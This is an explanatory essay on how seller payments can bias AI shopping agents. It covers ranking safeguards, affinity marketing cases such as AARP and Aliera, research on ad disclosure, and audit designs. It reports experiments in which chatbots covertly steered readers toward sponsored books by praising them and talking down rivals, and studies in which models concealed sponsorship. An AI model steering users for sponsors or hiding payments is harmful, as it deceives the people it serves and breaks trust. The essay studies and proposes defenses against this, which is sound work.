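The next table uses products A, B and C again to show what different safeguards would do if the operator would otherwise use a weight of 3.

| Safeguard | Product the agent recommends | What the household loses | What that product's seller pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | $8, and the product breaks its rule | $4.00 |
| Filter by the value rule | B | $1 | $1.50 |
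| Filter, then limit the weight to 0.5 | A | Nothing | $0.20 |
| Filter, then rank without payment | A | Nothing | $0.20 |
| Filter, rank without payment, and show B as a labelled ad | A | Nothing, unless it chooses B because of the ad | $0.20 |

Filtering products before ranking them is essential for strict rules, but its reliability depends on how well labels are checked. It also does little for matters of degree, such as hens' living conditions, where payment could push a slightly worse farm above a slightly better one every week.

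Limiting the weight on payments limits the household's loss, because a product can outrank a better one only if the difference in value is smaller than the weight multiplied by the difference in payment. With a weight of 0.5 and payments of no more than $1.50, the household can lose at most $0.75 on any item, although that could still add up to $30 over forty items. An operator can also evade the limit easily. The ranking depends on an estimate of what each product is worth to the household, so an operator that can't raise the weight can raise its estimate for B instead.

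Ranking without payment avoids arguments over how much weight to give it, but the operator has to keep payment out of everything that affects the ranking. If the operator trains the ranking system on clicks from when paying sellers had the best positions, the system will learn that their products are popular and continue to favour them after the payment data is removed. Trivago's top offers attracted 93% of all clicks, so this effect could be large. The operator should train the system on data from periods or users with no paid positions, or at least correct for position. It also has to ignore payment when choosing which products to compare.

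Separate ads like ChatGPT's keep much of the benefit that Sahni and Zhang found, since a new butcher can still pay to be seen. The household might choose B over A because of the ad, but it would see A first and know that B's seller had paid.

A separate ad is useless when the agent shops alone, because nobody sees it. A new butcher could still get into the comparison by submitting its products directly. If the operator charges a small fixed fee for this, the fee should apply whether or not the product passes.

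The best default is to filter products by the user's declared values first, rank the remaining ones without payment, and keep any ads separate. In the example, this would cost the operator $1.30 an order compared with filtering alone. An operator probably won't give up that money because of disclosure rules alone.

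## Working with churches, charities and membership groups

An agent that ignores payments when ranking products can still favour paying sellers if it trusts a group that those sellers pay. In affinity marketing, a group lets a seller use its name or membership list, usually in return for a royalty. Members tend to see the endorsement as a judgement of quality, but they can't tell from the logo whether the group compared ten products or signed with the only company that offered money.

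Suppose our household tells its agent to favour whatever its mosque recommends, and the agent adds $1 to the score of any recommended product. The best chicken is worth $8 to the household after its price, and the recommended one is worth $7.20. With the bonus, the recommended chicken scores $8.20, so the agent chooses it, which costs the household $0.80. If the producer pays the mosque 3% of a $12 price, the mosque receives $0.36. The household could have bought the better chicken, given the mosque $0.36 itself and still been $0.44 better off.

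If the agent recommends the chicken because of the royalty, that is capture, even though the operator earns nothing from it and an audit of the operator's accounts would not reveal it. But some families would gladly pay an extra $0.80 to support their mosque, and if they know about the royalty when they choose the chicken, they are getting what they asked for.

### What a group can contribute

A group can know things about local sellers that no product feed contains, such as which butcher has just changed suppliers. How much an agent can learn from the group's recommendation depends on how the group picks sellers. In this invented example, 80% of local butchers meet the household's standard.

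| How the mosque chooses | Share of reliable butchers it recommends | Share of unreliable butchers it recommends | Chance that a recommended butcher is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It visits the slaughterhouses | 60% | 10% | 96% |
| It recommends those who pay, and both kinds are equally keen | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| It recommends those who pay, and unreliable butchers are keener | 40% | 60% | 73% |

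In the last row, the household would do better to pick a butcher at random. Unreliable butchers may well be keener to pay than reliable ones, as dubious websites apparently were to get TRUSTe's privacy seal. But payment doesn't rule out proper checks. The large kosher agencies charge the companies they supervise and still inspect them.

Groups can also bargain. If 500 families at a mosque each spend $30 a week on meat, together they spend $780,000 a year, and a butcher might offer them 5% off to win their business. That would save each family $78 a year. For the same cost, the butcher could instead offer the mosque a 3% royalty and the families a 2% discount. The mosque would collect $23,400 a year, and each family would save only about $31. Members who hear that their group has negotiated a special deal should ask how much of the discount the group kept.

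### Are charitable sellers better sellers?

The best evidence for trusting a charity link comes from eBay, where sellers can pledge 10% or more of the price to a charity and eBay makes sure the charity gets the money. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, examined disputes in more than 2.7 million sales. About 1.1% of the sales led to an unresolved complaint from the buyer, usually that the item had not arrived or did not match its description. Sellers who linked all their listings to charity had about 40% fewer of these disputes than sellers who rarely did so. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for sellers' experience, prices and product categories, and it was not explained by buyers being reluctant to complain about charity items.

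The researchers explain this with a model in which people who enjoy giving also dislike cheating their customers. A donation can then identify honest sellers, even to buyers who don't care about the charity, as long as two conditions hold:

*net cost of donating to a generous seller < extra income from the charity link < amount donated*

Suppose a producer donates $1 for each chicken it sells and can charge $0.70 more because of the donation. If it values the act of giving at $0.60, it comes out $0.30 ahead. A producer that cares only about money would lose $0.30, so it won't copy the first. On eBay, sellers who donated 10% kept about 94% of the revenue they would have earned without donating, so the donations did not pay for themselves. The researchers could not rule out that donating paid off later for some new sellers by helping them build good ratings quickly.

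An agent could easily spoil this signal by boosting charity-linked products too much. If the boost made the link worth $1.50 a chicken, the producer that cares only about money would gain $0.50 by donating, and the link would no longer separate honest sellers from dishonest ones.

A royalty is an even weaker signal than a donation with a large boost, because a seller pays it to make sales and expects to earn it back. The eBay result is therefore poor evidence for trusting sellers that pay a group for its endorsement. The result also concerns faults that buyers could see. A seller who posts parcels on time may be more likely to respect a halal rule, but nobody has shown that.

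Unverified claims are worse still. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2018), in *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?*, studied eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 with phrases such as "Katrina Benefit" in the title but no donation through eBay's programme. Their sellers had lower customer ratings than those who made verified donations. Most buyers seem to have been wary. In the weeks after Hurricane Katrina, when such listings multiplied, the listings were 31 percentage points less likely to sell than ordinary ones. The few that sold fetched 14% more, perhaps because some buyers believed the claim.

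eBay later required sellers who made such claims outside its programme to show a letter from the charity. The share of listings with unverified claims had fallen by 90% by 2016. An agent that reads "supports our local mosque" in a product description should likewise confirm it with the mosque, or ignore it.

### AARP and UnitedHealthcare

AARP, the largest American association for older people, has nearly 38 million members. Since the 1990s it has lent its name to health plans from UnitedHealthcare, part of the country's biggest health insurer. The plans include Medigap policies, which cover costs that the public Medicare programme leaves to patients.

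For years AARP kept 4.95% of each Medigap premium and passed on the rest. On a premium of $200 a month, that comes to about $119 a year. According to ThinkAdvisor's *9th Circuit Reinstates AARP Medigap Suit* (2018), the original contract called this money an "allowance". AARP and UnitedHealthcare renamed it a "royalty" after AARP settled a dispute with the tax authority.

Several policyholders sued, arguing that the royalty was really a sales commission, which AARP could not lawfully collect without an insurance licence. In January 2018 a federal appeals court let one of these cases, brought by Jerald Friedman, go ahead. As Courthouse News reported, the court found the allegations plausible, which is all a claim needs at that stage, but it did not decide whether they were true.

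In another case, Helen Krukas alleged in her *Private Attorney General and Class Action Complaint* (2019) that AARP had tricked buyers into paying an undisclosed commission. AARP won in November 2021. According to Midpage's case summary, *Krukas v. Aarp* (2021), the court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown a concrete injury. They had received the cover they bought, at premiums state regulators had approved, and had no evidence that a cheaper comparable policy was available. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the royalty was a commission or whether AARP described it honestly.

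A shopping agent could preserve the evidence that these plaintiffs lacked by saving the price of every qualifying product at the time of each order. A user who later learned of a royalty could then check whether the endorsement had cost them anything.

The payments no longer depend on monthly sales. Axios' *UnitedHealth paid AARP $9B to sell Medicare products* (2025) reports that in 2024 UnitedHealthcare paid AARP a single royalty of just over $9 billion to cover the next 12 years, or about $750 million a year. Critics ask whether AARP can lobby impartially on Medicare while it takes so much money from companies that sell to Medicare patients. AARP replies that a separately managed subsidiary handles the deal, has no input on policy and reviews the products for quality and value.

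Because the payment is a lump sum, AARP earns no extra royalty when another member buys a policy. But AARP will presumably want another payment when the contract runs out, and an insurer would pay less to use AARP's name if it had stopped bringing in customers. So a fixed fee weakens the incentive to push sales but doesn't remove it.

Top Class Actions (2026) describes another lawsuit related to AARP's contract. The suit alleges that AARP and UnitedHealthcare sell Medigap plans while intending to deny claims. It concerns the insurance cover rather than the royalty, and the allegations are unproven.

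### College and alumni credit cards

American banks have long paid colleges and alumni associations to use their names on credit cards. The Credit CARD Act of 2009 barred card companies from offering students gifts on or near campus to get them to apply. It also required the companies to report their agreements and payments every year, and the colleges to make the agreements public. The figures below come from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *College Credit Card Agreements* (2025) and are not adjusted for inflation.

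| | 2009 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 1,045 | 369 | 133 |
| Open accounts | 2.04 million | 854,000 | 560,000 |
| Payments to colleges and groups | $84.5 million | $34.1 million | $20.0 million |
| New accounts | 55,747 | 62,540 | 51,801 |

Payments fell by 76% between 2009 and 2024, but the number of new accounts fell by only 7%. The marketing continued on a smaller budget, and much of it targeted former students. Alumni associations accounted for just over half of the open accounts and payments in 2024.

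The law probably contributed to the fall in payments, but these figures can't show how much. They start in the year Congress passed the Act, so there are no earlier years to compare, and banks were also cutting back after the financial crisis. The figures don't include interest rates or fees, so they can't be used to judge whether the cards were a good deal for the people who signed up.

The requirement to publish agreements worked badly at first. The CFPB found that most colleges did not make the agreements easy for students to find, and two years later the CFPB (2016) still found that many of the largest colleges did not publish them.

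Even published totals can be hard to interpret. In 2024 Bank of America paid about $20 for each open account, while Pennsylvania State Employees Credit Union paid almost $2,000. Some agreements also cover bank accounts and other products, so the credit union may not have paid a hundred times as much for card customers. An operator that reports royalties should therefore say what each payment was for.

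### Health plans sold to Christian households

Members of a health care sharing ministry pledge to uphold certain religious values and pay a monthly amount, which they expect the ministry to spend on one another's medical bills (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2021). Trinity HealthShare, later renamed Sharity Ministries, was one such ministry, run as a Christian non-profit. A separate company, Aliera, marketed, sold and administered its plans.

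Sharity filed for bankruptcy in mid-2021 and then shut down. Christianity Today's *Health Care Sharing Ministry Sharity Leaves 10K Families with Millions in Unpaid* (2022) reports more than $50 million in unpaid bills for around 10,000 families. An American Bankruptcy Institute report gives a much higher figure of roughly $318 million in allegedly unpaid bills, for which members were pursuing Aliera. It says they could expect to recover at most ten cents on the dollar.

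In October 2019, well before the collapse, New Hampshire regulators ordered Aliera and the ministry to stop issuing or renewing plans in the state, after dozens of complaints. About 1,400 residents had signed up by then, according to the New Hampshire Union Leader.

ABI reports that two federal court rulings in November 2021 found that Aliera had misled or defrauded members. In one, a court in Kentucky entered judgments of nearly $4.7 million. The judge declared that Aliera should have been subject to the state's insurance laws, according to a newspaper report reposted in HEALTHYLIVE's *Aleria Companies and bankrupt Trinity HealthShare told to pay $4.7 million* (2021). Aliera's representatives had repeatedly failed to appear, so the Kentucky judgments did not follow a contested trial.

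Sharity's liquidator alleged that Aliera had taken as much as 84% of members' payments for itself and its insiders, according to the Atlanta television station WSB-TV. If so, as little as $80 of a $500 monthly payment was left for medical bills. New York's financial regulator made a similar allegation, and California's attorney general sought to hold Aliera's owners personally liable.

AARP's members and Trinity's both bought health cover under a name they trusted, but state regulators had approved the price of AARP's Medigap policies. Trinity's members had no such protection, so they depended far more on the ministry being trustworthy. A group's recommendation can likewise do a great deal of harm if a shopping agent accepts it instead of checking the product, but little if the agent has already checked.

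### How shared faith can lower scrutiny

Regulators call a scheme affinity fraud when it spreads through a religious, ethnic or social group, often with the help of someone who belongs to the group or pretends to. The fraudster benefits from the trust that members have built over years of dealing with one another. Members who believe in the scheme recommend it to their friends, who may find it rude to question a fellow member about the accounts even if they would question a stranger.

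Members of a large, trusting group can also become less careful. Suppose 200 families join a plan, and each has a 5% chance of checking the plan's finances. At least one family will almost certainly check. But if each family assumes that the others have already checked, and its chance of checking falls to 0.1%, the chance that anyone checks is only 18%.

Aliera's founder had served time in prison for fraud and perjury, according to Rabey in *Christian ‘Health Share’ Ministry Left Members With Millions In Unpaid Medical Claims*. An agent could look for such convictions by searching court records for every seller a group recommends, at little cost and without offending anyone. If it adopts the group's list without checking, it will spread one bad recommendation to every member who uses the agent.

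Researchers can count only the affinity frauds that someone has discovered, so it is hard to say how common they are. The true number could be higher, because some victims complain to their elders instead of the police. If 40 of 100 known frauds spread through religious groups, that would not mean sellers endorsed by a church are especially risky, because nobody has counted the honest ones.

Whether a fraud is discovered also depends on the product. Sharity's members sent in medical bills and noticed when the bills went unpaid. A household that buys wrongly certified chicken through its mosque gets no such signal, so frauds involving credence attributes are probably under-represented among known cases. Past cases show how fraudsters exploit trust, but an operator can't use them to work out how much weight a recommendation deserves.

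### How two values-based companies earn money

Gloo, an American technology company, sells software and services to churches and Christian organisations. Gloo Holdings' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, lists four sources of revenue: subscriptions, advertising and marketing services, marketplaces, and technology projects. One subscription product includes Ministry Chat, an AI assistant that is trained on a church's own content and answers its congregation's questions. A Gloo subsidiary sells advertising space aimed at Christian audiences, mainly to faith-based organisations but also to selected secular advertisers.

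Gloo already has relationships with churches, an assistant for their members called Ministry Chat, a marketplace and a business selling access to Christian audiences. Combining these would produce an agent much like the one in the mosque example, although Ministry Chat is not a shopping agent and Gloo's description of it does not mention ads. Gloo has a history of losses and warns investors that it may be unable to continue without profits or new capital, so a church that signs up should ask for a written promise that advertisers will never influence the assistant's answers.

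PublicSquare began as a marketplace for conservative shoppers and businesses. PSQ Holdings' *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports that the parent company wound down the marketplace on 31 December 2025, after deciding that a sale or partnership would not be worth the effort. PSQ Holdings now processes payments, runs a fundraising service for political campaigns and non-profits, and offers consumer credit, mainly for outdoor and shooting goods. The credit business earns money from interest, loan sales, rent on leased goods, and fees from retailers and others.

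PSQ Holdings also says it may use some of the marketplace's customer relationships to support its financial business. This is normal for a company, and the filing contains no evidence that it has misused anyone's data. But people who join a service because it shares their values may not expect it to become a lender. A group that gives a company its members' details should settle in advance what happens to those details if the company changes its business.

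### Terms for a partnership

An operator that wants to work with a mosque, a charity or a membership group could write these terms into the contract.

1. **Disclosed royalties.** The operator publishes who pays the group, how much and for what, and the agent tells members about the payment wherever it mentions the recommendation. It can't rely on the group to do this, as the college agreements showed. American churches don't have to file the public annual returns that most charities do, so members may have no other way to find out.
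2. **No payment per sale.** In the mosque example, 500 families that bought the recommended chicken every week would earn the mosque $9,360 a year in royalties. If ten sellers each paid a fixed $900 for an inspection instead, the mosque would receive $9,000 whichever seller the families chose. Each applicant should pay whether or not it passes, and part of the money has to cover the inspections. The contract should also run for a year or two rather than 12, so that the group can drop a seller without giving up a decade of income.
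3. **Open criteria.** The group publishes its standard and recommends every seller that meets it, with a lower fee for small shops. The agent applies the household's own value rules first. After that, it shows the recommendation as information and adds nothing to the product's score unless the user asks it to.
4. **Member exit.** A user can turn off the group's recommendations with one tap and keep everything else, including the halal filter. The group never learns who has done so, because some people would otherwise stay for fear of seeming disloyal. If the partnership ends or the company changes hands, the operator deletes the membership data instead of transferring it.
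5. **Independent complaints.** Complaints go to someone whom neither the group nor the seller pays, and who can suspend a recommendation during an investigation. New Hampshire acted on Aliera only after dozens of complaints. An operator that sees complaints from every congregation using its agent could spot a pattern sooner. It should pass serious cases to the regulator, and also warn members directly, since many of them will otherwise hear about the problem only from the group that recommended the seller.

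## Telling users about payment

If the contract with the mosque works, the agent will mention the producer's royalty whenever it passes on the mosque's recommendation. Laws on search results and advertising take a similar approach, on the theory that people who know about a payment will take it into account, but evidence from AI shopping suggests that many of them won't do so.

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

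*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards. Software randomly assigned sponsored status to a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone whose choice was unaffected by sponsorship would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

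The first experiment, in January 2026, had three groups of about 400 people. One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. Another used a chatbot that fetched five books at a time and showed the sponsored one first, but described them all neutrally. The third used the same chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The researchers didn't tell any of these groups about the sponsorship.

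In February, two more groups of about 400 people used a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. The other group's chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

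| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The five models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) did not differ significantly in any group.

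The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Going by the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. Even a 12-point reduction would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, so the comparison depends on the January and February recruits being alike.

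Covert persuasion was less effective but still led about twice as many people to a sponsored book as chance would. Only 14.6% of that group reported any steering.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

In the group with undisclosed persuasion, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and praised it in superlatives almost every time. They also discouraged people from choosing unsponsored books, either by attaching caveats to them far more often or by describing them flatly, without giving a reason to be interested. They rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false.

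Salvi and colleagues found that caveats and flat descriptions of the rival books predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their tactics to suit each conversation. Praise was also so common that the study could hardly measure its effect.

If talking down the alternatives is what sways users, a label might not help. Readers who see "Sponsored" beside one book learn that somebody paid to promote it, but not that the payment also made the chatbot unenthusiastic about the other four.

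### Were the readers worse off?

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, since people who merely went along with a suggestion should have readily taken the money.

The result is some evidence against the idea that persuasion left people with books they didn't want. But it is only weak evidence about whether they would have preferred another book. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $3 and the one they would otherwise have chosen at $4. They would keep either book rather than take $1, so the test would not detect the $1 loss. Persuasion led 39 more people in every hundred to a sponsored book than the search page did. If each lost $1, they would lose $39 in total without any change in the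 share who kept their books.

The test was also rather crude. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people gave theirs up for a dollar. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2.

The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and let people change their minds. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with persuasion, including the one that had seen labels all along. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up. The fall was 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. Some people evidently minded the sponsorship, though they may have resented the manipulation rather than found a better book.

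The experiment is strong evidence that a commercial instruction can change what people choose, but it doesn't show how much they lose. The loss is easier to identify when a user has declared a value. The halal household might happily keep a badly certified chicken rather than take $1, but the chicken would still break its rule.

The effects could be larger or smaller for groceries. The readers did not spend their own money, chose only once and had agreed not to look the books up online. A household that shops every week could become suspicious of its agent, or trust it so much that it stops checking. The sponsors were also chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would target the people most likely to buy.

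### Why people may not discount paid advice

People can miss an ad label altogether. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked ads into its answers. It personalised the ads to the interests and personality it inferred from each user's messages. An experiment on 179 people compared three chatbots: this one with an ad label, the same one without a label, and an ordinary chatbot.

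Even when the ads were labelled, 49% of people didn't notice any. With about 60 people per group, the true figure could plausibly be between 37% and 62%. Many people saw that the chatbot had mentioned products but didn't consider this advertising. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it labelled the ads. An operator that cares about its ratings therefore has a reason not to label ads unless the law requires it.

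Very few people clicked on the label to find out more. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. An operator should therefore make sure its agent answers truthfully when a user asks whether anyone paid for a recommendation.

People can also notice a disclosure and still fail to discount the advice enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the warning gave them permission. The guessers allowed for only some of the exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than they would have been without the disclosure.

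A language model may not need to feel licensed in this way, since it can follow its instructions regardless. In the book experiment, the chatbots used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them. The one notable difference was that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The people who write a model's instructions could still feel licensed, and might approve more aggressive selling, reasoning that the label has already warned everyone.

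Disclosure can even pressure people to comply. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was biased. The pressure fell if someone else made the disclosure or people could decide in private. Few people would worry about offending a shopping agent, but a family that reads "this purchase supports your mosque" may feel that choosing another chicken is stingy, so the agent should never tell the mosque what the family chose.

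### When a label attracts customers

A field experiment on mobile search supports a more favourable view of advertising. In *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (2020), Sahni and Nair randomly varied whether users of a restaurant-search app in several Asian cities could tell that a listing was a paid ad. Users who could tell were more likely to call the restaurant than users who saw the same listing without the disclosure.

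The users apparently took the ad as a sign that the restaurant was good. That can be sensible, because a restaurant gains less from attracting customers it expects to disappoint. The experiment suggests that labels don't always reveal a trick, and that labels may do honest sellers little harm.

The same inference would be a mistake for halal chicken, because a producer can skip proper slaughter and still keep its customers. A label that made the household trust this producer's chicken more would do harm. Users of the app also judged the listings for themselves, while the chatbots in the book experiment argued for particular books. The two results are compatible, since people may cope better with a labelled listing than with a labelled adviser.

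### What the law requires a label to say

The FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertising treats an ad as misleading if its format leads reasonable consumers to believe it is something other than an ad. Any disclosure has to be clear and prominent enough to correct that impression. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons the user is seeing it. These requirements, like the Act's ban on targeting by religion, may not apply to a private conversation with an agent.

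These rules suit ads that have a clear beginning and end. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, divide paid influence on AI systems into four levels:

1. The system mentions a particular product.
2. It changes how it describes a kind of product or a choice.
3. It directs the user towards a particular action.
4. It gradually changes what the user wants.

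A label works best at the first level, where it can appear next to the product. Suppose a group of producers pays an operator to have its agent describe stunning as "widely accepted". The household might then loosen its rule, even though the agent never mentioned any producer or chicken product. There would be nothing obvious to label, although this payment could be worth more to the producers than any ad.

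A label can also disappear before it reaches the user. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes how *Time* magazine creates versions of its articles for AI systems to read, including information sponsored by brands. An AI system that uses this information in an answer may drop the "sponsored" label. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has reportedly blocked this material. Other operators could do the same, or have their agents keep the label in their answers.

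### Sales talk in religious or moral terms

An agent that knows a household's values could use them in a sales pitch. It might describe a chicken as "slaughtered without stunning and certified by B", which is useful information, or as "a chicken your family can be proud to serve at Eid", which provides no information and assumes the family is Muslim because of its diet.

Several findings suggest that the second kind of pitch could work. In the book experiment, the chatbots often linked sponsored books to what readers had said they liked. When they did this more for sponsored books than for others, readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book, even after the researchers accounted for the other tactics. This too is a correlation, and the chatbots appealed to readers' taste in books, not to their religion or ethics.

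The evidence on personalised political arguments comes from an earlier randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues, in which people debated policy questions with either GPT-4 or another person. According to Maier and colleagues, GPT-4 was roughly 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. That information included age, education and politics, but not religion.

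Research on moral language suggests the same. *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that American conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading a message about purity and contamination, a moral concern that tends to matter more to them than to liberals. The message was meant to win political support, and participants didn't have to spend money.

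None of these studies tested whether an agent sells more by appealing to a buyer's faith or ethics. The effect could be larger than with books, because these commitments matter more to people. The appeal could also backfire, since devout buyers may be quick to notice a chatbot using their religion to sell to them. An experiment could test this by randomly giving people either a factual or a devotional description of the same product.

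Without waiting for the result, operators could let an agent mention a user's value only to state whether and how a product meets it, in the same words for every product that does. This rule would remove nothing useful, and it would also prevent the uneven praise that the chatbots gave to sponsored books.

### OpenAI's Sponsored Agents

An operator can move a sales pitch to a separate conversation instead of labelling it within an answer. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents. A person who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent.

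Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI is testing sponsored agents with selected advertisers in the United States. Users can tell the agent what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI labels the conversation and describes it as "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the chat in which the ad appeared.

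This goes further than other services' arrangements. Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot put ads below its answers and briefly explained how each ad related to the conversation. Google could show ads above or below its AI-written search summaries and, in some countries, inside them.

If OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence, the halal household would be in a better position than the readers in the book experiment, whose only adviser was working for the sponsors. The household could hear a producer's pitch and then go back to ChatGPT's original list, which advertisers could not change.

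The label still can't make the sponsored agent impartial. The fourth group of readers experienced something close to an AI promoting products in a labelled conversation, and more than half of them chose a sponsored book. That result is a reason to test how often users of Sponsored Agents return to the original list before buying, and what they choose if they do. Their choices may differ from the readers' because they have already clicked on an ad and presumably know whose products they are discussing.

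Separation can also fail in less visible ways. A household may tell the producer's agent which certifiers it accepts, so it should know in advance whether the producer can read or keep the conversation. The operator has to keep the sponsored conversation out of the main agent's memory. If the producer's agent talks a parent into saying that stunned chicken is fine this once, and the main agent saves this as a rule, the exception will apply to every later order. If the producer's agent calls a chicken halal, the main agent should treat this as the seller's claim and look up the certificate as usual.

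### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also defend themselves, at least in a simple case. In the flight tests, Maier and colleagues tried four short additions to the user's message, including the request for a comparison table. The results for the other three help explain why that request worked so well.

| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
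|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most effective request was for a table, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction achieved most of the reduction by itself. The tests can't show how well a table would work without it.

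This matters for declared values because the cheapest product is often not the one the user wants. A price rule gave the right answer for two similar flights, but a household that cares how hens live can't tell its agent to pick the cheapest eggs. It would have to say how much extra it will pay for better conditions, and an agent that favours a sponsor could exploit any vagueness in that instruction.

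The tests also used small or fairly old models, and they used a single fixed random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Users would have to know that the problem exists and remember to ask every time.

There is still good reason to expect tables to help. In the book experiment, the chatbots wrote much more about sponsored books and described the others flatly. A table with the same columns for every product leaves less room for that. For the household's chicken, the columns could be price, certifier, stunning, last inspection date and what the seller pays. The operator should fill them from its own records rather than let the model write them, since a model could present "halal-friendly" as a certification.

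### A disclosure for the halal household

A useful disclosure would tell the household who paid, whether the payment changed the order, and what the agent would have recommended otherwise. Take products A and B from the ranking example, and suppose that either chicken is worth $20 to the household. A costs $12 and B costs $13. Payments have put B first, so the agent could show this message above the product:

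> **Producer B pays us $1.50 if you buy this chicken.** Because of payments from sellers, it is first on your list instead of second. Without them, we would recommend producer A's chicken, which also meets your halal rule and costs $12 instead of $13. Producer A pays us $0.20. **Switch to A**

To write the second sentence, the operator has to rank the products twice, once with the payments included and once with every payment set to zero. This resembles the test for payment sensitivity, except that it sets all sellers' payments to zero at once.

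The second ranking is reliable only if payment hasn't affected it indirectly, for example through clicks that sellers gained from earlier paid positions. An operator that can't rule this out shouldn't claim that payment made no difference.

The third sentence gives the best option on the unpaid ranking, so A is the right comparison even though its producer pays a little. If the message had to name a product from a seller that pays nothing, the operator could choose an expensive chicken from a seller outside its network, and B would look like a bargain.

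Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the payment disclosure from the payment records, because models often concealed sponsorship in the flight study by Wu and colleagues, and the chatbots selling books sometimes presented it as a recommendation. The disclosure should appear before the agent describes the chicken, and again beside the total when the household approves the order. If the mosque receives a royalty, the disclosure should include the royalty and its amount.

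When payment hasn't changed the ranking, a shorter message is enough, such as "Producer A pays us $0.20 if you buy this chicken. It would be our first choice anyway." People would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on all forty items, so the agent could show the full message only for items that payment has moved in the ranking and list the rest on the receipt.

If a household lets its agent buy without approval, nobody will read a message about seller payments before the purchase, so the agent should buy the best option on a ranking that ignores those payments. A monthly statement can list what sellers paid, but it comes too late for the household to return food it has already eaten.

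No published study appears to have tested a message like this one. The message gives users more to act on than the word "Sponsored" because it names a better option and lets them choose it with one tap. An operator could test the message by showing it to randomly chosen users and comparing how often they buy B with how often other users buy B from an unpaid ranking. If users who see the message still buy B more often, they aren't fully allowing for the payment, and the operator should take payment out of the ranking.

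## Testing an agent for paid influence

A trial of the payment message would test only one safeguard. To find out whether sellers' money influences an agent at all, an auditor has to switch payments on for some shoppers and off for others. Half of the shoppers should also declare a value, so that the auditor can check whether payments influence the agent more when it shops for them.

### Four groups of matched shoppers

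The auditor invents many households, each with its own budget, address and shopping list, and makes two copies of each. One copy tells the agent, "We keep halal." The other gives a sentence of similar length unrelated to food, such as "We prefer Thursday deliveries." *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) used a similar control when testing sellers' claims on AI shoppers, because a model might react to the presence of an extra sentence rather than its content.

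Software then randomly turns payments on or off for each run, which makes four groups. All four groups use the same five chickens, which are equally good and all permitted by the halal rule. Between runs, the software shuffles the producers' names, prices and positions, and picks one producer at random as the payer. With payments off, the agent should recommend that producer about 20% of the time.

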